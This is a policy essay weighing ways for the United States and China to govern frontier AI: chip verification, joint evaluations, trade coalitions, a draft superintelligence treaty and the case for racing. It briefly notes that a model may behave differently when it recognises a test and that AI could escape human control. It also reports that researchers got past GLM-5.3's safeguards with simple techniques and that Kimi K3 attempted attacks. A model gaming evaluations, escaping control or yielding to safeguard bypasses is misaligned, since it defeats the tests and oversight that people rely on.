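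A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as non-invasive and finds that governments could introduce it with existing technology or legal frameworks, although they don't yet use it to enforce export controls. The method doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. Its weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

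Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more ambitious device, a second processor that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitor the data and instructions going in and out. It could certify that a model's training stayed below an agreed amount of computing without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its keys. It could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking a large training run that had no licence.

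Both governments would have to trust the device, so Petrie and colleagues want its design to be public. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In August 2026, IFP still considered none of the main verification technologies mature. It noted that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world were working on them.

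Another method, confidential computing, would confirm that a model evaluation is authentic. A good test result means little if the developer tested one model and released another. In confidential computing, which some recent Nvidia chips support, a protected area of the chip runs only code that both sides have approved. The developer supplies the model and the examiner supplies the questions, but neither sees the other's material. Both see the result and can confirm that the tested model matches the one in use. The examiner's questions also need to stay secret, because those about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge.

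The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange in which each party kept its data private. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the industry could use their approach at scale today. It is probably good enough for commercial models, but Harack is not confident it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

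An authentic result can still mislead because, as Dong points out, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Nuclear inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. Even within one country, a shared metric is hard to agree on. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) soon replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity had three drawbacks as a basis for limits.

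*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimated which agreements states could already verify and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
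| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

The agreements that states could already verify in 2025 did not require anyone to hold back a model. Critics of narrow cooperation can reasonably fear that this will not change. Two governments could spend years comparing tests while their developers raced towards systems that nobody could control. Sheehan admits that the parallel approach may not be enough. Excluding chips protects the talks from trade disputes but also removes something one side might offer in return for restraint.

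Supporters reply that early contact makes later cooperation possible. RAND's example is the permissive action link, a device that helps prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Previous contact helped the United States share this technology with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact hindered sharing it with China and Pakistan.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the existing talks between the American and Chinese militaries on maritime safety as a model. They conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful. In their version for AI, the two sides would agree on definitions of incidents, set up procedures for notifying each other and review incidents afterwards. But a dialogue can last for years without addressing the most dangerous matters.

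Narrow talks look more promising if officials use them to prepare for restraint. IFP wants the US–China dialogue to develop guidelines for a sudden acceleration in AI progress and to discuss which verification tools the two countries would use. Wagman wants them to agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on the work they would slow or pause if those signs appeared. Such a deal is easier to sign because neither country has to stop anything right away. It could still fail later, when the country in the lead has good reason to deny that the signs have appeared.

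MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss red lines only after the talks had restored "a minimum level of trust", and RAND also hopes that contact will create some trust. Both are therefore closer than Sheehan to those who would build trust first. Unlike that camp, they expect specialists to build it by working on AI, without waiting for military rivalry to ease.

### Access without much trust

Verification needs some trust too. A state that wants to prove its compliance has to let outsiders learn something about its systems, and they might use what they learn against it. Harack and colleagues call this trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical ones do. Neither the Chinese army nor the Pentagon would want foreign inspectors in a data centre it uses.

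The methods that could prove the most while revealing little are also the least ready. Baker and colleagues think states could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation, but staff would need protection from their own government. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections could begin immediately and often substitute for missing technology. Governments would still have to be willing to admit inspectors.

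A state can begin with checks that need little or no permission from its rival. Satellites and intelligence agencies already provide some information about a rival's data centres and power supplies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the United States could try out verification methods while enforcing its export controls and later use the same methods to monitor international agreements. China may not accept that as a neutral starting point, since the controls exist to stop it from getting advanced chips.

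Tools that both countries help to develop would have a better chance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, discusses how to pursue research on verification that both sides could trust. If a device's design is public, each government can have its own engineers attack it and look for backdoors. Each government would still have to trust or inspect the factory that made the device, but it would not have to rely on its rival's good intentions.

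## The case for imposing standards from above

Talks and inspections work only with governments that agree to them. Supporters of imposition worry about governments that won't agree, and would penalize states that refuse a safety standard.

Supporters of imposed standards argue that waiting for consent takes too long. More than two years passed between Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests and the INF Treaty, and in that time an AI developer can replace its best model several times. One careless developer may also be enough to cause a disaster that everyone else tried to avoid. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused frontier development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the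 pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Governments solve this kind of problem at home by imposing rules. A city inspects restaurant kitchens whether or not the restaurants trust each other, and a restaurant that pays for clean equipment knows that its competitors have to pay too. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that national rules can stop companies in one country from undercutting each other on safety, but that countries can still compete by weakening their rules. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so someone else would have to impose the standards, such as a leading state that controls chips, a coalition that controls markets, or a treaty body with enforcement powers.

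### How a penalty can replace trust

In the trust game, a trustworthy state should hold back powerful models only if it thinks the chance *p* that its rival is trustworthy is at least 2/3. If any state that refuses to hold them back loses 1 point, refusing yields 1 + *p* on average instead of 2 + *p*. Cooperating still yields 4*p*, so the threshold falls to 1/3. A penalty of 2 points lowers it to zero.

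A penalty can also work on an untrustworthy state, which gets 4 points from exploiting its rival and only 3 from mutual cooperation. Reassurance doesn't help with such a state. But once the penalty exceeds 2 points, the state does better by cooperating whatever its rival does, so neither side has to guess the other's intentions.

The threat has to be believable, though. Suppose the penalty is 3 points but a state sees only an even chance that anyone will carry it out. The expected penalty is then 1.5 points, and an untrustworthy state will cooperate only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to cooperate, so trust matters again. A great power can make punishment less likely by threatening to retaliate, which a small state usually can't do.

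### A leading state that controls chips

Few companies can make the chips that frontier models need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with nuclear technology. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips.

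"Chips for safety" would ease those limits in exchange for safety commitments. The United States would name the safety measures it wanted, such as independent tests before release, and China would commit to them. American officials would then license the sale of some advanced chips, check whether China was complying, and stop further sales if it wasn't.

Belfield proposes a broader version for all countries. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only countries that met its requirements could import the most advanced chips. Governments would first give every such chip an identity number and record it in a registry. They would then track each transfer, audit chips at random and eventually require security features on the chips.

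*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), a Carnegie commentary published in May, urges the United States to reject any trade of chips for safety cooperation, as it did in 2024. Singer spends only one sentence on this, but the rest of the commentary suggests a reason. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The talks made no meaningful progress. Offering chips now could lead to the same conversation.

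The other reason is that China has started to invest in safety for its own purposes. Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. So the United States may not need to offer China anything in return for precautions it has its own reasons to take.

The bargain also has a timing problem, because China would keep the chips it received even if it later broke promises meant to last for years. More chips would help Chinese developers train more capable models, which could increase the danger that the promises were meant to reduce. Chips that needed regular licence renewals to keep working would give the United States leverage for longer, but Beijing would have to accept that Washington could shut down Chinese data centres.

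Supporters of the trade can answer that chips are one of the few things China wants enough to accept real limits in return. But if China refused, it would be no worse off, because the United States already withholds the chips for military reasons. To penalize a refusal, Washington would have to tighten its export controls, and for that it needs help from the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the machinery for producing advanced chips.

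A leading state also has nobody above it to enforce its good behaviour. Testing is voluntary in the United States, so China could fairly ask why it should accept a condition that the United States doesn't impose at home.

### A coalition that controls markets

The proposal from Trager and colleagues would spread the work of punishment across many countries. It covers civilian AI, which excludes systems that a state builds for sensitive purposes such as its military or spy agencies. Its models are the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. It would work roughly as follows:

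1. Countries that already regulate AI help others to set up regulators, by sharing good practice and exchanging experts.
2. A new International AI Organization works with these regulators to agree on minimum standards.
3. The organization certifies countries, and not individual companies. To pass, a country must write the standards into its law and show that it can enforce them.
4. Members refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs for AI.

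In one version of the standards, each country would require three kinds of licence: one for any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, for example 10²⁴; one for any company that trains such models; and one for any data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Data centres couldn't provide computing to unlicensed developers.

Certifying countries helps protect secrets. American regulators would inspect American developers and Chinese regulators would inspect Chinese ones, so neither country would have to let foreigners examine its best models. Smaller countries could ask the organization to inspect companies for them. But the organization would rely heavily on national regulators, and a government that wanted to protect its own developers could pass good laws and then inspect leniently.

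Trager and colleagues also address a common weakness of sanctions, that each country would like the others to bear the cost. They suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. Punishment would be the default, and members would have to agree to change the rules to avoid it. But Trager and colleagues warn that if an important market left, others might follow and the stronger arrangement could collapse.

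A country's incentive to comply depends heavily on the size of the coalition imposing the standards. Suppose the country earns $10 billion a year from AI exports, and complying would cost it $3 billion. If the coalition's members buy 80% of those exports, refusing would cost $8 billion, so the country should comply. If they buy only 20%, refusing would cost $2 billion, so it is cheaper to stay out.

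China would be hard to pressure in this way because its home market is huge. The ban would also hurt members. As more factories use AI, a rule against products that rely on uncertified AI could cover ordinary Chinese goods such as cars, which many members would not want to give up. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 are even harder to stop at a border. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to cover software.

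The great power that refuses could also be the United States. Without compulsory licences, it would not meet the version of the standards described above. A coalition would have very little leverage if it tried to withhold chips from the country whose companies design most of them.

Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers have less in common on AI than they had on nuclear weapons, which they all wanted to keep from other states. A small group of friendly countries could start sooner and share secrets more easily, but outsiders would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate. Outsiders might also have a better case against the group in a trade dispute. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict trade for safety or security, but they may have to show that the restriction is necessary, which is easier if it follows an internationally agreed standard.

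Even if a coalition included both great powers, its rules would not cover military AI. A government that disliked the civilian rules could move its riskiest project into the military.

### A treaty with powers of enforcement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think developers are not on course to make such a system safe and would halt progress towards it until that changes, possibly for decades.

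The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ on a model that already exists | Banned |

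These limits are strict. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the ceiling. People could keep using existing models, but developers would need a special exemption to train another on that scale.

To enforce the limits, countries would first have to find the chips. Within 120 days, each would move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to declared sites that inspectors could visit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small, unmonitored cluster would be very slow.

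Better methods could undermine the ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After two years, a developer would need only one ninth of the original amount, so a model that the ceiling had ruled out might become possible. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

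A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's governing council could then order more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Other members would agree in advance not to treat such an action as aggression if it met the treaty's conditions. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters first.

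The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each could veto its decisions. Together they could put enormous pressure on almost any other country. But either could block a formal finding against itself if it cheated. The draft would still let the other act alone on credible evidence, which could mean bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq among their precedents for protective actions, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

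So the treaty could impose a standard on the rest of the world only after Washington and Beijing had chosen it for themselves. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough to do so in mid-2025, and that the treaty would give up America's lead. In September 2026, after the heads of some leading AI companies called for slower development, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering" would disrupt global AI governance (People's Daily Online, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). His statement gives little sign that Beijing wants a halt, though one answer at a press briefing doesn't establish what China would do in a negotiation.

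Because the political will is missing, Scher and colleagues describe how governments might reach the treaty in stages. In the first, the two presidents would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. In the second, officials would set up secure communication lines, exchange confidential information each year about their most dangerous systems, and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of monitoring chips. The treaty would take effect in the fourth, and the last two would be for solving the safety problems and, eventually, building superintelligence safely.

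The early stages closely resemble narrow cooperation. They make the plan more realistic, but it loses much of the speed that makes imposition attractive, because nobody could compel a country to do anything until the fourth stage.

### Chips, smuggling and rare earths

All three approaches rely partly on withholding chips, and that penalty weakens as China learns to make its own. Huawei already sells AI chips, and each new American restriction gives Chinese developers another reason to buy them. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence think China could lead the world in large language models by 2030 despite the US controls, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*. If this forecast is roughly right, the United States has a few years to use chips as leverage.

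Smuggling weakens the penalty sooner. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had uncovered a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give, that would buy about 5,000 H100s. Export controls could still slow China down despite losses of this size, which are small compared with China's total supply. But the same losses would defeat the draft treaty, because at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 5,000 H100s would pass its ceiling in a little over two days. A ban that nobody may break even once therefore needs far tighter control of chips than a policy of staying ahead.

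China can also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines. It announced much wider controls that October. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and the two sides suspended some of their new export restrictions for a year. The dispute was about trade, but China could also restrict exports to a country that punished it over AI safety. In the trust game, the risk of retaliation lowers the chance that anyone will carry out the penalty.

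### Rival blocs

A country under pressure from one group can look for partners in another. The United States formed Pax Silica to secure the supplies needed for AI. By the summer of 2026, it had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean notes criticism that the group is non-binding and unfocused, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

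In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, South Korea and Britain, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), a report by the news agency PTI in Deccan Chronicle. InternetUA reports that the signatories will identify infrastructure that China could interfere with, and better protect AI technology that could give another state a military or intelligence advantage. The pact sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

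The declaration gives the coalition approach some of the members it would need, including countries that are important to chipmaking. But its purpose is to protect supplies and technology, and it does not make access depend on how developers test their models. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, said that American-led systems should become "the global default". Countries that hear this may doubt that a later safety requirement is about safety.

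A pilot project in Panama is closer to the system that certification would require. It checks the origin, custody and compliance status of cargo such as chips and critical minerals, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). The United States said it was still evaluating the project. The project could in principle also record whether a shipment was going to a country with an approved AI regulator.

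China objects to these arrangements as attempts to exclude it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accuses them of blockading the AI supply chain.

China has also built its own group. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Its stated aim is to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi also promised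 developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which gives them a reason to work with China other than avoiding penalties.

The two groups overlap. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, a founder of the Chinese organization, as a member of Pax Silica. Such countries could help spread a common standard across both groups, but they can also turn to one group if the other makes its conditions too strict.

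The United States may try to make countries choose between its coalition and rival ones. In August 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian responded to a report that the United States planned to tell signatories of a related AI partnership that they couldn't also belong to "duplicative initiatives". Lin said that countries had the right to choose their own partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). An ultimatum would increase American leverage over the countries that stayed, but those that left would give China more customers outside the coalition, so China would lose less by refusing the coalition's standards.

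## The case for securing a technological lead first

Withholding chips or closing its market gives a state leverage only while other countries need what it sells. People who put the technological lead first therefore want the United States to get well ahead of China before accepting limits on its own developers. They think easing the rivalry is itself dangerous, because a country that slows down as a gesture of goodwill might never regain its lead.

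The argument has four premises:

1. China would exploit American restraint.
2. A clear lead would give American developers time to spend on safety.
3. Other countries would follow the leader's standards.
4. The United States should negotiate only from a position of strength.

### Who holds this view

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the AI race (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). He argued that a country with a two-year lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, but that two months would be too short. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once China saw that it couldn't win. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, similarly proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage, partly by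 limiting its adversaries' access to chips, and then offer them a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds a milder version. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said Washington wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). On 10 November he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). On 20 November he said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military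 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Bessent made the November remarks while promoting talks with China, so he clearly doesn't think the United States must finish building its lead first. He wants to talk while the United States is ahead, without giving up the lead in the process.

### Relative gains and the trust game

International relations theory gives a reason to think that building trust won't be enough. In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states considering a deal ask who will gain more, because a rival could use its larger share to harm them. Joseph Grieco expressed this as a formula in 1988. If a state gets *V* from a deal and its rival gets *W*, the deal is worth *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*) to the state, where *k* measures how much the state cares about the gap.

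In the trust game, a trustworthy state gets 4 points from mutual cooperation and 3 from exploiting a rival that is left with 0. Under Grieco's formula, mutual cooperation is still worth 4, since there is no gap between the two states' payoffs, but exploiting the rival is worth 3 + 3*k*. If *k* is more than 1/3, the state would rather exploit its rival than cooperate, even if it is certain the rival is trustworthy. So a government that cares enough about staying ahead behaves like an untrustworthy one, and reassuring it doesn't help.

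The size of *k* depends on what a rival could do with an advantage. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that relative gains hinder cooperation mainly when a state could benefit from using them to attack. Nuclear weapons make attacking a great power very dangerous, which should keep *k* low. But AI might weaken that protection, for instance by helping one country find another's nuclear submarines.

Some agreements also give neither side much to gain at the other's expense. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said the two presidents' agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". The worry that a rival will gain more is a stronger objection to sharing technology than to a rule like this.

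### Would China exploit restraint?

Supporters of a lead can point to the Soviet Union, which secretly kept making biological weapons after signing the ban on them. The evidence about China's intentions on AI is less clear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence that China was racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Chinese models have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't establish what Beijing intends.

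The case for securing a lead first may not depend much on China's intentions. If American developers paused and Chinese developers carried on as usual, the Chinese would catch up without breaking any promise or trying to exploit the pause.

Overtaking the leader might be harder than catching up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that followers can learn from the leader's models, for example by distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If the leader stopped releasing better models, the follower would have nothing new to copy and would have to make the next advances itself. A short pause might therefore end the American lead without putting China far in front.

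China might also take the lead by theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to hold off the best-equipped states. Anyone who wants to preserve a lead should therefore want strict standards for protecting model weights, even if they slow developers down.

### How large the lead is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

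*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI in October, compared models' hacking ability. Two government bodies had estimated the gap earlier in the year. The American testing centre, then called CAISI (2026), evaluated two Chinese models, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) tested one of them for hacking ability.

| Measured by | Chinese model | Ability | Gap |
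|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | About 3 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the lead shrank from eight months to three. However, AISI used consistent methods to measure the gap in hacking ability, and found that it had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI later judged that the gap had "broadly held".

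The size of a gap also depends on which dates are used. Raschka dates a model from the day its weights become public, which for Kimi was 4 November and put it 64 days behind. But according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, which would put it 52 days behind. Raschka also warns that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A government deciding whether it can risk slowing down would need to know about those.

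The lead also varies by skill. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but scored 54% on a test of building attacks that exploit those flaws, compared with 78% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The American lead over China is much larger in chips than in publicly available models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Having about seven times as much computing power has so far given the United States a lead of only months in publicly available models.

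### Whether months are enough

A lead of a few months could allow steady work on safety, though not a long pause. Suppose the United States is three months ahead of China and both progress at the same speed. A three-month American pause would use up the lead. If American developers instead moved some staff and chips to safety work, and as a result progressed 10% more slowly than China, they would lose a tenth of a month each month and the lead would last two and a half years. At 25% slower, it would last a year.

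How a country gets its lead also matters. If the United States races and reaches a dangerous level of AI six months sooner, then pauses for six months to make it safe, it resumes on the day it would have reached that level anyway, so racing has given it no extra time. Its researchers would, however, have had six months to study a more capable model, which supporters of racing consider a real benefit. Slowing China down, for example with export controls, would widen the gap without making dangerous AI arrive sooner.

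### Would others follow the leader's standards?

Some Chinese developers have taken precautions similar to those of American developers. Z.ai said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations, according to eWeek. Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

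The safeguards in Chinese models have still been weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but government testers found a similar problem in another Chinese model. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the safeguards of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, did not stop it from attempting attacks.

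Even where Chinese developers do take precautions, the American lead may not be the reason. They also have to satisfy Chinese regulators and may want to reassure foreign customers. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a team that knows it is behind may either skimp on safety or stop taking risks.

### The costs of racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if it wins. They list five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe: systems could escape human control, someone could misuse them, a country could start a war to stop its rival from getting these systems, rapid change could make societies collapse, or people could gradually hand over power to machines. Making AI do what its developers intend solves only the first. The others need laws, agreements and time for institutions to adapt, and a race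 leaves countries with fewer laws and agreements and less time.

Racing also makes safety tests less useful. Finding out that the next model is dangerous helps a developer little if it can't stop without falling too far behind its rivals.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Doing so might require an enormous lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing or copying models. If so, being a few months ahead or behind would matter less than racers think.

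They use these arguments to revise the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. The table shows one country's payoffs at each step.

| Step | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

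Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. With the last row's payoffs, holding back yields 5*q* on average and racing yields 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, so holding back is at least as good if *q* is 1/3 or more. With the payoffs in the row above, holding back is at least as good only if the country is certain that its rival will do the same. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but the case clearly depends heavily on the final step. Racing could still be the safer choice for a country that doubts its rival will hold back, so showing that a race is dangerous isn't enough.

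For that final step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that countries could work together on safety techniques, ways to prevent misuse, and verification, which would also make military escalation less likely. They don't estimate how likely governments are to agree, or say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. Supporters of a lead may think the United States is in this situation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely.

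### Sabotage as a deterrent

A bid for dominance might also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI that could dominate it. The state might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the rival's data centres. If both sides expect this, neither should try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

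Suppose China counts American domination as a loss of 100 points, covert sabotage as a loss of 5, and bombing a data centre, which could start a war, as a loss of 30, and that either attack would definitely stop the American AI project. Sabotage is then worthwhile for China if it thinks the project has more than a 5% chance of leading to domination, and bombing is worthwhile if it thinks the chance is more than 30%. A bigger American lead raises that chance, so a lead large enough for Americans to feel safe slowing down may also be when China is most tempted to attack.

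The main objection is that this kind of deterrence could lead to nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that as developers improve their security, sabotage may stop working and leave missiles as the only threat. A government might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. The threat deters only if both governments know about it and believe it.

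Deterrence probably wouldn't last either, since better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers make progress without huge data centres that a rival could attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence could allow time for safety work and agreements. They are unsure whether states should pursue it, because a race could lead to nuclear war too.

### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

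The best evidence for securing a lead first comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities about five months later. Anthropic used its lead for safety in this case, although this is the company's own account.

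Anthropic used the time to help others defend themselves and kept developing more capable models. The time was not always enough. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by analyzing fixes that had not yet reached users.

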